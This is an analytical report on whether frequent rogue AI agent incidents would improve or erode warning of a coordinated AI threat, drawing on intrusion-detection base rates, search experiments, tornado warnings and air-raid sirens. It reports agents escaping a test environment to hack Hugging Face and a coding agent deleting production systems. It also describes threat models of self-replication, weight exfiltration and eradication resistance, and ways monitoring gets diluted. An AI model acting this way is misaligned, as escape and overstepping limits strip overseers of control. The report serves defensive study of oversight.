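# Whether constant rogue AI incidents would improve or weaken warning of a coordinated AI threat

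## The question, the two views and what counts as warning

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal with little human involvement by taking a series of actions, such as browsing the web, writing and running code, reading email and operating other software. Agents sometimes do things nobody asked for. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of machine-learning tools. Anthropic and Google later made similar disclosures, according to Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* (2026). None of these incidents ended in catastrophe, but they raise the possibility that misbehaving agents will become a permanent nuisance, like spam and online fraud.

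People who study AI risk worry that many AI agents could work together to do serious harm or escape human control. Such an event would be rare and may never happen. It is unclear whether a steady stream of smaller incidents would make defenders more or less likely to notice it. One view, based on the example of cybercrime, is that the incidents would lead to funding for sensors and specialists that would also help against the larger threat. The other is that long queues of alerts would tire analysts, and people would come to see rogue agents as nothing special.

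Few writers have put the question in this form. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Signals in the Noise*. They interviewed 14 practitioners about how open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, might detect AI systems that operate outside human control. Their paper appeared on 23 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, and they concede that nobody has validated their methods against real cases of loss of control, because nobody has confirmed one. Most other writing on the subject concerns "warning shots", events that might frighten the public or governments into action. That question is related but separate, because public fear does not help an analyst tell one log entry from another, and an analyst may well spot a dangerous campaign when newspapers have lost interest in rogue agents.

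### The nuisance and the threat

In this report, rogue AI activity means actions by AI agents that no responsible person authorised and that break the limits their operators set. Some cases are hard to classify. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that received a routine bug-fix task in December 2025, judged it most efficient to delete and rebuild the production environment, and caused a 13-hour outage. In their account, the system was working as designed. Whether the agent broke a limit depends on whether anyone had set one. Much everyday rogue activity will probably be closer to this, a bad decision by an agent with too many permissions, than to an escape.

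Epidemiologists call a disease endemic when it is always present in a population at a roughly steady level. Rogue AI activity would be endemic if, on any given day, some AI agents were doing things their operators had forbidden, at a rate people had come to expect.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published a threat model of "rogue replication" in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR, defines autonomous replication as the ability of AI systems to copy themselves, spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles without human help. By its account, models can already rent cloud servers, write self-propagating code and, where security is simple, copy out their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also argues that a population of replicating systems might last because copies that hide better,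 earn more or resist interference would displace the others, so attempts at eradication would select for the agents that are hardest to eradicate.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a work of speculative fiction that branches off from the story-form forecast *AI 2027*, gives the most detailed account of the endemic state. In this scenario, the first wave of self-copying agents appears in mid-2026, after a sufficiently capable model becomes free to download. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027. In November, about 70% earn money, 20% fight cyberwars, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% try to cause destruction. Governments cannot remove them all without shutting down most data centres, so they pursue the most harmful first and tolerate the rest.

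The real incidents of 2026 have had a different origin. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside an evaluation that OpenAI had set up, and they did not have to support themselves. Endemic activity could therefore come from escaped copies that support themselves or from regular incidents of misbehaviour by agents in ordinary use. For warning, the volume of activity matters more than its origin.

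A coordinated AI threat consists of many AI agents working together towards serious harm or loss of human control. Warning is meant to catch this rare event. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats a powerful rogue AI as a new class of threat actor that security doctrine overlooks, since defence planners prepare for hostile states and hostile groups of humans. A hundred thousand agents that each run a separate fraud are an expensive nuisance rather than a coordinated threat. Coordination is not sufficient either. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, several hundred thousand rogue agents join human activists in a campaign for AI rights, which is coordinated but appears to be political. Agents in that scenario also constantly drift from the harmless categories into the destructive one, so defenders could not rely on the two groups staying separate. An agent that they had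 correctly classed as a nuisance might be part of a more serious threat within months.

Defenders may therefore become very good at handling incidents without becoming better at catching the threat. Handling an incident means isolating the agent, restoring the data, compensating the customer and closing the case. This ability is a form of resilience. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, defines resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient organisation can still miss a campaign, because the campaign may consist of a thousand small incidents, each of which somebody closed correctly. This report concerns only the ability to catch the threat.

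### How incidents could sharpen warning

The sharpening view holds that constant incidents would improve warning. Rogue agents cost their victims money, so companies, cloud providers and governments pay for monitoring, such as activity logs, network traffic monitors and records of who rents computing power. Monitoring all year gives them a baseline of the normal level and kind of activity, which makes departures easier to notice. Analysts learn to recognise agents' tracks by working on many cases. Organisations that keep losing money to the same agents also have a reason to share what they have seen. This sharing could be decisive in detecting a coordinated threat, since each victim might see only a fragment of it.

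Much of the argument depends on whether defenders have a baseline, meaning a record of normal behaviour to compare new activity with. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two strategies for finding intruders in computer systems. Signature detection looks for behaviour defined in advance as bad, and it does poorly against new attacks. Anomaly detection models normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so it has some chance of catching a new attack. A coordinated AI threat has no precedent, so defenders have no signature for it and would have to find it as an anomaly. Without years of recorded agent activity, they would have no baseline for doing so. This is the best reason to think that a world with constant incidents could be safer, in this one respect, than a quiet one.

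Axelsson also notes that an attacker can gradually train an anomaly detection system to treat his illegitimate activity as normal. Constant rogue activity could have the same effect without an attacker. If a year of records already contains thousands of agents that rent servers under false names and leave messages for one another, those behaviours are part of the system's baseline. Bollinger and colleagues list twelve observable traces of an AI system beyond control, and they rate one of them, continuous activity at an inhuman pace, as low in value because it is easy to mimic. If rogue incidents were constant, this trace would be even less useful, because it would show only that an agent was active, which everybody would already assume. Traces that show a mismatch between means and ends should stay useful for longer. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed favoured two of these,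 doing far more than a task requires and bringing state-level sophistication to a trivial objective.

Incidents also train analysts only if somebody finds out what happened in each case, so a thousand poorly explained incidents would teach them less than fifty that were properly investigated. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the example of the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, traced the probable cause to abraded wiring near a leaky coolant line, and went on to build craft that reached the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI company whose model misbehaves cannot trace the fault in that way, and instead retrains the model until the behaviour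 becomes uncommon. Outsiders learn even less. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the security firm Manifold examined 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 and found that 24% came with a full account of the root cause and 12% with the exact model and version.

Hardly anyone has defended the whole chain for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor supply parts of it. They recommend early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers because these would help whatever course AI takes, but their case for resilience does not depend on incidents making defenders more perceptive. They also point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, draws on news reports, so its baseline reflects what journalists found worth reporting. That bias would make small departures from normal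 hard to detect.

In the Rogue Replication Timeline, "constant AI-generated crises create sustained political will for coordination", and governments respond with systems to monitor computing power and strict identity checks on cloud companies' customers. Incidents therefore lead to more monitoring in this scenario, but political will doesn't ensure that anyone could pick a coordinated campaign out of the data.

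### How incidents could dull it

The dulling view starts from the same increase in incidents and sensors. This produces more alerts, most of which turn out to be minor. Analysts and their managers then raise their threshold for paying attention, usually for good reason, since they have other work. When the decisive alert arrives, either nobody reads it or somebody reads it and explains it away.

An unread alert is a failure of triage, the process of deciding which alerts get scarce human or machine attention, and in what order. More staff or better software can help. An alert that an analyst reads and dismisses is a failure of belief. One source of this failure is habituation, a weakening response to a signal that has often been followed by nothing serious. Extra staff would not cure habituation, because new analysts would soon have the same experience.

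Yudkowsky and Soares give the clearest account of how people might stop believing warnings. *The Lemoine Effect*, another part of their supplement, starts with Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI first, and too early. Others dismiss it, correctly given the technology of the day. The alarm is then hard to raise again, even when the technology has caught up with it, because people have learned not to take that concern seriously. Nobody has to be foolish for this to happen, since every dismissal except the last is right and the last feels no different from the others. Yudkowsky and Soares are blunter about escape attempts: "When the AIs try a little harder to escape tomorrow, it won't be news."

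Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024) he argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, so one observer sees a near miss and another sees a minor bug, since patched. He adds that early attempts at deception or escape will look amateurish, even endearing. His example is "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose threats against users became a joke that people set to music. Developers patched the symptoms, the public grew used to it, and by 2024 a new model that could imitate Sydney on request impressed nobody. Gwern links this to the normalisation of deviance, a pattern that investigators find behind many industrial accidents. Small faults cause no immediate harm, and people with an incentive to carry on conclude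 that the danger was never serious.

Both arguments are about how people in general interpret AI misbehaviour, and neither includes measurements of analysts at work. They are also strongest where interpretation is already loose, and an analyst with a good baseline and a written procedure has some protection against the public mood. Bollinger and colleagues add a mechanism that does affect people at work and requires no false alarms. They found that human oversight degrades as agents prove useful. Operators check outputs less critically, lose track of what an agent has done over time, and hand over decisions they never meant to. The agents' long record of good service makes operators less vigilant, and a population of mostly harmless agents would add to that record every day.

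A system can also produce many alerts and still miss the important one. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis-prediction tool from the software company Epic that had looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts.

### A yardstick in four steps

To compare cases as different as tornado sirens and computer break-ins, it helps to split warning into stages that each case must pass. Warning capacity is the chance that defenders sense, read, recognise and act on signs of the rare event in time. Sensing means that some instrument or person registers the sign. Reading is the work of triage: the alert gets somebody's attention, or that of a machine able to judge it. Recognition means that the reader sees the sign for what it is. Action means that somebody with the power to respond does so. In symbols,

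P(warning) = P(sensed) × P(read) × P(recognised) × P(acted on),

where each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded: P(read), for instance, is the chance that defenders read an alert, given that they have sensed the sign behind it. A failure at any one step loses the warning. A step that comes too late counts as a failure, which is why detection delay, the time from the first harmful act to its discovery, also belongs in any comparison. It differs from the delay before the public hears. IT Brew's figure of a median 70 days between the first action in an incident and the company's disclosure includes time in which the company may have known.

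Multiplying the four steps together has consequences that can be easy to miss when the two arguments are told as stories. The figures below are invented, and they hold action at 1 so that any differences come from the other three steps.

| Invented world | Sensed | Read | Recognised | Acted on | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, few incidents | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Endemic, well staffed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.34 |
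| Endemic, neglected | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.016 |

In the quiet world, there are few sensors but also few alerts, so defenders read every one. They have little experience, so they have only an even chance of recognizing a threat in what they read. The chance of warning is more than twice as high in the well-staffed endemic world, even though analysts leave 40% of alerts unread. The neglected endemic world has the same sensors as the well-staffed one but only about a twentieth of its chance of warning. That is roughly a ninth of the chance in the quiet world, which has far fewer sensors.

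On these figures, with sensing at 0.8, the endemic world gives a better chance of warning than the quiet one only if the chances of reading and recognition, multiplied together, exceed about 0.19. Analysts who recognise 70% of the real signs they read can leave nearly three quarters of alerts unread and still break even. If they recognise only 20%, they must read 94% of alerts to break even. Raising sensing from 0.3 to 1 multiplies the chance of warning by little more than three, whereas neglect at a single later step can reduce it to almost zero. The number of new sensors, or the money spent on them, is therefore weak evidence for the sharpening view without evidence of what happened to the alerts.

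Public alarm matters for action. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists suddenness and surprise among the criteria an event needs to meet to move governments. People get used to harms that build up gradually, and endemic activity is by definition neither sudden nor surprising. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, is more hopeful. It reports from personal experience that concern has grown very fast since the start of the year, and argues that smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face attack can draw enough attention to change policy without mass casualties. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI itself called the attack a warning shot "for the world", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since converged on calls to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (2026).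 But those reactions followed the first big incident of its kind, so they cannot show how governments would respond to the five-hundredth. They also don't improve sensing, reading or recognition.

Action can also fail because whoever detects the threat keeps it secret. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional scenario, a cloud provider notices several accounts buying large amounts of computing power with cryptocurrency, all running unusually heavy workloads. Staff work out that the customer is probably a highly capable AI. Reporting it would mean confiscation without compensation, so the provider, or a rogue employee, copies the model's weights and sells access to them. Sensing, reading and recognition all succeed, but nobody else is warned. The incentive to stay quiet is plausible even though the episode is invented.

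### The base-rate problem

The dulling view rests on arithmetic that holds however alert and well-meaning the analysts are. The base rate of an event is how often it occurs among everything that raises an alert. A false alarm here is an alert that defenders mistake for the rare event. When the base rate is very low, most alarms are false even if the detector is excellent.

Axelsson introduces the problem with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease, because healthy people are so numerous that the 1% of them who test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher chance because they neglect the underlying rate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

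He then applies the same theorem, that of Bayes, to a small computer installation with a few dozen users. It produces a million audit records a day. Two attempted intrusions occur daily and each leaves traces in about ten records, so two records in every 100,000 belong to an intrusion. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, the quantity of interest is the chance that an alarm is genuine:

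P(I given A) = P(I) × P(A given I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A given I) + P(not I) × P(A given not I)].

If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one innocent record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are genuine. If it catches a more realistic 70% of intrusions, the share falls only to 58%. The false alarm rate matters far more. At one false alarm per thousand innocent records, about 2% of alarms are genuine even if the detector catches every intrusion, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

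Axelsson doubted that the ratio of intrusions to records would improve, because faster computers would produce more records and intrusions probably wouldn't multiply at the same pace. The ratio would improve only if intrusions became much more common, and they would then be a worse problem than false alarms. Endemic rogue AI activity creates a similar difficulty. The incidents are common, but they are not the coordinated threat that a warning system is meant to detect. They add to the records that must be searched, and each one looks more like the target than an innocent log entry did.

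To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose one real coordinated campaign occurs each year, defenders have an 80% chance of catching it, and they mistake 1% of ordinary rogue incidents for a campaign.

| Ordinary incidents a month | Error rate | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year, on average | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 12 | 0.8 | about 1 in 16 |
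| 10,000 | 1% | 1,200 | 0.8 | about 1 in 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 12 | 0.8 | about 1 in 16 |

At 100 incidents a month, the defenders face one false alarm a month, which a serious organisation can investigate thoroughly. At 10,000, they face more than three a day. To restore the old odds, they must cut their error rate a hundredfold to match the growth in incidents. Overall accuracy would not show whether they had succeeded, because a monitoring system that never declared a campaign would be right about all 120,000 ordinary incidents in a year and miss only the one real campaign.

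Neither volume is absurd, though the available counts measure different things. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, or about 50 a month, covering AI incidents of every kind (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Manifold's ledger has 59 rogue-agent cases over more than a year. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents, some of them ordinary internal tests, according to Digital Trends. If that is roughly right, the number of incidents depends heavily on who is counting and what they can access, and an analyst inside a large AI company already faces the volume at the unfavourable end of the table.

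One way for defenders to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second sign before they declare a campaign. Suppose that an ordinary incident shows the second sign 1% of the time and a real campaign shows it 80% of the time, independently of the first. At 10,000 incidents a month, false alarms then drop from 1,200 a year to 12, and about one alarm in 20 is real. But defenders now catch 64% of campaigns instead of 80%, and catch them later. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, since a clumsy agent that shows one sign tends to show the other. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* develops a related idea for computer networks, called waiting-time policies, because acting on every signal costs too much and ignoring the signals makes the system useless. Erbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, return to Axelsson's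 problem and argue that researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true ones. That proposal suits the sharpening view, because constant incidents supply many false positives to study. It is unclear whether studying them could deliver a hundredfold improvement.

Defenders could also investigate every alarm. If each false alarm takes one person one day, 1,200 a year is work for about half a dozen people, a trivial expense compared with a threat to human control. In principle, then, odds of 1 in 1,500 need not cause defenders to miss anything. But Axelsson believed that a low share of genuine alarms would teach a security officer to ignore them all, even when there were few enough to check every one. When he wrote, no experiments had tested this in intrusion detection, and he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most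 operators would stop trusting a device altogether well before half its alarms were false. He also repeated old security lore that a burglar should tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

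## Whether people stop responding to frequent alarms: search experiments, tornado warnings and air-raid sirens

Axelsson predicted that security officers would learn to ignore a noisy detector, but he had no experiments on intrusion detection to draw on. Researchers in other fields have since measured how people respond to rare targets and frequent alarms. Some studied airport screeners and radiologists, who look for one dangerous thing among many harmless ones. Others studied how the public responds to tornado warnings and air-raid sirens. Analysts watching for a coordinated AI threat would be in the screeners' position, so the search experiments bear on whether they would recognise it. The managers and officials they report to would be more like the public, because they would have to decide whether to act on an alarm that somebody else had raised.

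### People who search for rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that mimicked X-rayed luggage, with semi-transparent photographs of objects overlapping on a noisy background. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one in a hundred did, they missed 30% and decided much faster that a picture contained no tool.

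Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. One cause is that people who rarely find a target inspect less of the image before they declare it clear, which *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes as a low quitting threshold. Another is that they become less willing to report a target, so they can miss one even after looking at it. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who search for rare targets show both changes, and their false alarms fall along with their correct finds.

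Training does not remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily work. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in the single session, where half the cases had cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for US airport screeners, and for drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. At least one study, reported in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices. But the task was fairly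 easy and people made few errors of any kind, whereas finding a coordinated AI campaign in server logs is unlikely to be easy.

The prevalence effect supports the sharpening view. An analyst who reads logs for months without finding a rogue agent will probably start to skim. If rogue agents were endemic, the analyst might find one every morning and have reason to keep reading carefully. If this cut misses from 30% to 7%, the chance of spotting a target would rise from 70% to 93%, and the overall chance of warning would rise by about a third if the other steps stayed the same.

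### Whether the nuisance and the threat count as one target

That gain depends on whether looking for ordinary rogue agents is the same task as looking for a coordinated threat. Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers searched for the same kind of target, tools, whether tools were common or rare. An analyst in a world with constant rogue AI incidents would find many small frauds and, perhaps once in a career, a coordinated campaign.

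A closer comparison comes from a luggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of these searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players spotted the 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff's explanation is that searchers respond to how often each item turns up and give low priority to those that hardly ever do. Finding plenty of other contraband did not keep players alert to the rarest kinds. Some of the difference may come from unfamiliarity, since players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, but analysts would have the same problem with a coordinated AI threat, which nobody has seen.

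Wolfe and his co-workers have also tested whether adding common targets helps people find rare ones. This was one of seven remedies for the prevalence effect that they tried and that *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises. Others included having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only remedy that improved detection of rare targets was to give searchers bursts of trials in which targets were frequent and they learned whether they had been right. This also produced more false alarms. The failure of the added common targets is the most direct evidence against relying on everyday incidents to keep analysts ready for a rare threat.

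Everyday incidents could even make a coordinated threat harder to notice. Radiologists who have found one abnormality in an image are more likely to overlook another, an error that psychologists call a subsequent search miss. They may feel that the search is over or keep looking for more of what they just found. Similarly, an analyst who traces strange network traffic to an agent running a small fraud may be satisfied with that explanation and close the case without noticing that the agent was taking orders from another agent. If rogue AI incidents were constant, there would nearly always be a minor first find like this to distract the analyst, but there would seldom be one if incidents were rare.

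People also change how they define a category when examples of it become more or less common. David Levari and colleagues called this "prevalence-induced concept change" in a 2018 paper in *Science*. In their experiments, volunteers judged whether dots were blue or purple, and as the experimenters made blue dots rarer, the volunteers began to call some purple dots blue. The researchers found the same pattern when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. Warning people about the effect did not prevent it.

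This seems to contradict the prevalence effect, since when targets were rare, people judging dots reported more of them and people searching luggage reported fewer. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compares the two effects and examines the role of feedback. Feedback could plausibly explain the difference, because people who learn immediately whether they were right have less freedom to change what they count as a target. The kind of target probably matters too. A picture either contains a hammer or doesn't, but there is no sharp line between blue and purple, or between a careless agent and a dangerous one.

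If the shift also works in the other direction, constant incidents would lead analysts to regard fewer kinds of incident as serious. An agent that copied itself to a rented server would have alarmed almost anyone in 2025. After five years of such cases, an analyst might sincerely classify another one as routine fraud. Rules that a machine can apply would offer some protection. For example, a rule that flags any exchange of instructions between agents from different customers would still flag the same exchanges after five years.

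The sharpening view is therefore better supported for catching individual members of a coordinated campaign than for recognising the campaign itself. If analysts must find any agent that breaks its limits, the campaign's members are ordinary targets, and frequent practice should help analysts find them, though somebody still has to notice that the agents belong together. A campaign as a whole is more like the rarest items in the luggage game, and years of catching fraudulent agents may not help analysts much in finding it.

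### Fake threats in real luggage

Airports make targets more frequent through threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns afterwards that the threat was fake, whether or not he spotted it, and supervisors get a record of how often he did. The technique therefore combines more frequent targets with feedback, as Wolfe and his co-workers did successfully. A security team could do something similar by planting traces of an invented AI campaign in its own logs.

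Screeners almost never meet a real bomb, so it is hard to measure whether the technique helps them detect one. A high score on the inserted images may not carry over to real bombs. Experiments built on the same idea give mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cautions that frequent targets lead to extra false alarms, which can be a serious drawback in radiology and baggage screening. In mammography, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials, extra cases meant to keep readers alert, did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Paying for a second reader may be a better use of the money.

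More false alarms would be particularly unwelcome in a world with constant rogue AI incidents because of the base-rate problem. Planted campaigns would also train analysts only on the kinds of campaign their designers had thought of. Still, they would give analysts some practice in looking for coordination, which small frauds cannot provide, and would show managers whether anyone noticed the planted campaigns.

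Managers could also change how analysts are rewarded. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that target frequency influenced search more than reward did when the two conflicted. Even so, volunteers found rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. Many organisations judge analysts by how many cases they close, so a thousand frauds count a thousand times as much as one campaign.

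### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms. The service tracks this share as the false-alarm ratio. The ratio varies from place to place, so researchers can test whether people pay less attention to warnings where the ratio is higher, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used a regression to compare casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as the tornado's intensity and how much advance warning people had. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. These effects are large, and casualty counts don't rely on people reporting their own behavior accurately.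 But Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings. They inferred from the casualties that fewer people took shelter in areas with more false alarms.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of one of 17 storms or warnings, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. In the regression, a ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of acting by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

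Yet the same people had little idea how common false alarms were in their area. About 65% rated their frequency 1 or 2 out of 10, although the false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. Once Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict the ratio people perceived, and the perceived ratio did not predict whether they acted. People who trusted their local weather forecasters more thought false alarms were rarer.

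Trainor and colleagues advise treating the result with care. Only 11% of the households they tried to interview took part. Everyone interviewed about the same event shared one county false-alarm ratio, so the study compares 17 places rather than 804 independent cases. The regression also did not include storm strength, although the events ranged from false alarms to tornadoes near the top of the damage scale. If the counties with many false alarms had weaker storms, people there may have had less reason to take cover.

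Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. They surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States online in the summer of 2016 and matched the answers to five years of county warning records. On average, respondents thought 39% of warnings were false alarms, while the actual average for their counties was about 87%. Perceived and actual false-alarm ratios were uncorrelated. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings a county had received predicted whether people said they had taken action. People who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to say they had acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

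Lim and colleagues' estimates are precise enough to exclude an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues reported, so they probably didn't miss one of that size by chance. Trainor and colleagues asked about one warning within the past month, whereas Lim and colleagues relied on people's memory of a past tornado alert, and people may remember the times they took cover better than the times they didn't. The studies also covered different regions. About 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the records had been false. If false alarms do most of their harm as the false-alarm ratio rises from low to high, there would be little further harm to detect in those counties.

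It is also unclear why people who perceive more false alarms should act more often. Perhaps people who take shelter at every warning are more likely to notice when no tornado comes. Respondents also said they felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings. But 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, and people's predictions about their own behavior are weaker evidence than their actual behavior.

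People in both surveys were poor judges of how often the alarms were false, so neither survey supports the fable's account, in which villagers notice the false alarms, lose faith in the boy and decide to stay at home. If false alarms do make people less likely to act, as Simmons and Sutter, and Trainor and colleagues, found, the cause must be something other than a conscious count, perhaps habit or watching the neighbours. Asking analysts or officials whether they still trust AI monitoring alerts would therefore be a poor test of whether frequent alerts have dulled their response. A manager would do better to record how long they take to respond and how much they check.

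The disagreement affects where to set the threshold for an alarm. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, US forecasters have begun to demand stronger evidence before they issue a tornado warning, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give less notice of the rest. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms has merit, while Lim and colleagues recommend that forecasters issue a warning when in doubt. Anyone who sets the threshold for declaring a coordinated AI threat would face the same choice with far less data.

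On either reading, the effect is much milder than Axelsson expected, since the share of tornado warnings that are false long ago passed the level at which he thought most operators would give up. People may tolerate false warnings because sheltering takes only minutes and a tornado can kill. Warnings are also infrequent, averaging about 12.6 per county over five years in Lim and colleagues' study, so we can learn little from them about how people would respond to an alarm every day.

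### Air-raid sirens in Ukraine

Ukrainians have had alarms at a rate closer to that. Between the Russian invasion in February 2022 and the end of May 2023, more than 25,000 air-raid sirens sounded across the country, or about 1,680 a month, according to volunteers' figures reported by USAGM, the US government's foreign broadcasting agency. The danger was real throughout, and people who ignored a siren could die.

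Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, measured how people responded to more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022. They used anonymous location data from 17 million mobile devices, which covered about 60% of Ukraine's connected population, and compared how far devices moved in the ten minutes before each alert and the thirty minutes after. Movement was not unusual before the alerts, which suggests that people were not acting on some earlier sign of danger. It rose sharply afterward as people went to find shelter.

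The response was strong from March to June and much weaker from July to September. Such a decline could have at least three explanations other than alarm fatigue, and Van Dijcke and colleagues tested each one.

Altitude data from the phones do not suggest that people had switched from running along the street to sheltering somewhere closer, such as a basement. Devices moved downwards after an alert in the first two months, but this movement shrank to roughly zero later in the war. Van Dijcke and colleagues also tested whether people were staying indoors with two walls between themselves and the outside, as the government had advised since March. They looked separately at devices at least 100 metres from home and at devices on the move, whose owners were unlikely to be sheltering in this way. The response of both groups fell by almost the same amount as everybody else's.

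Van Dijcke and colleagues found that the response to alerts fell at a similar pace whether the local false-alarm rate was high or low. This was true whether they measured that rate over the previous two weeks, one week or three days. The result is evidence against the remaining explanation, that people had sensibly learned to discount unreliable alerts. If they had, the response should have fallen more slowly in places where alerts were usually followed by an attack.

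People's response to the air-raid alerts varied with how long they had recently spent under alert. In March and April, people with a lot of exposure over the previous 21 days responded about as strongly as people with little. Later, the response fell further among those with more exposure. Van Dijcke and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue was the main cause of the decline, although they describe the extra decline among the heavily exposed as marginal.

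Their tests rule out the explanation that people were only adjusting to false alarms, but people could have had another good reason to respond less. Even when an alert is accurate, a missile is unlikely to hit any one person, and each trip to a shelter takes away sleep or working time. Someone who ran to the basement every night in March may have decided by July that the risk did not justify the disruption. People who had spent the most hours under alert had lost the most time, so they would have had the strongest reason to stop. Phone records cannot show whether people stopped because they were exhausted or because they had made this judgment. The effect on warning is much the same either way, since fewer people respond when the siren sounds.

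Despite fatigue, the warning system kept most of its value. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that the response to alerts prevented 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 45% of the number recorded, compared with nobody moving at all. If people would have done some sheltering without alerts, the figure is 1,269, or about 35%. A further 8% to 15% of the casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at the start. These estimates are rough because they assume that the relationship between movement and casualties early in the war also held later.

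This supports part of each view. Frequent alarms made people less likely to take action, the last of the four steps, even where the threat was deadly and obvious, but some people still acted. The comparison with AI has an important limit. Ukrainian sirens warned of the missiles themselves, so civilians knew what the worst case looked like, whereas an official who has received two hundred reports of misbehaving AI agents may have seen nothing worse than a deleted database.

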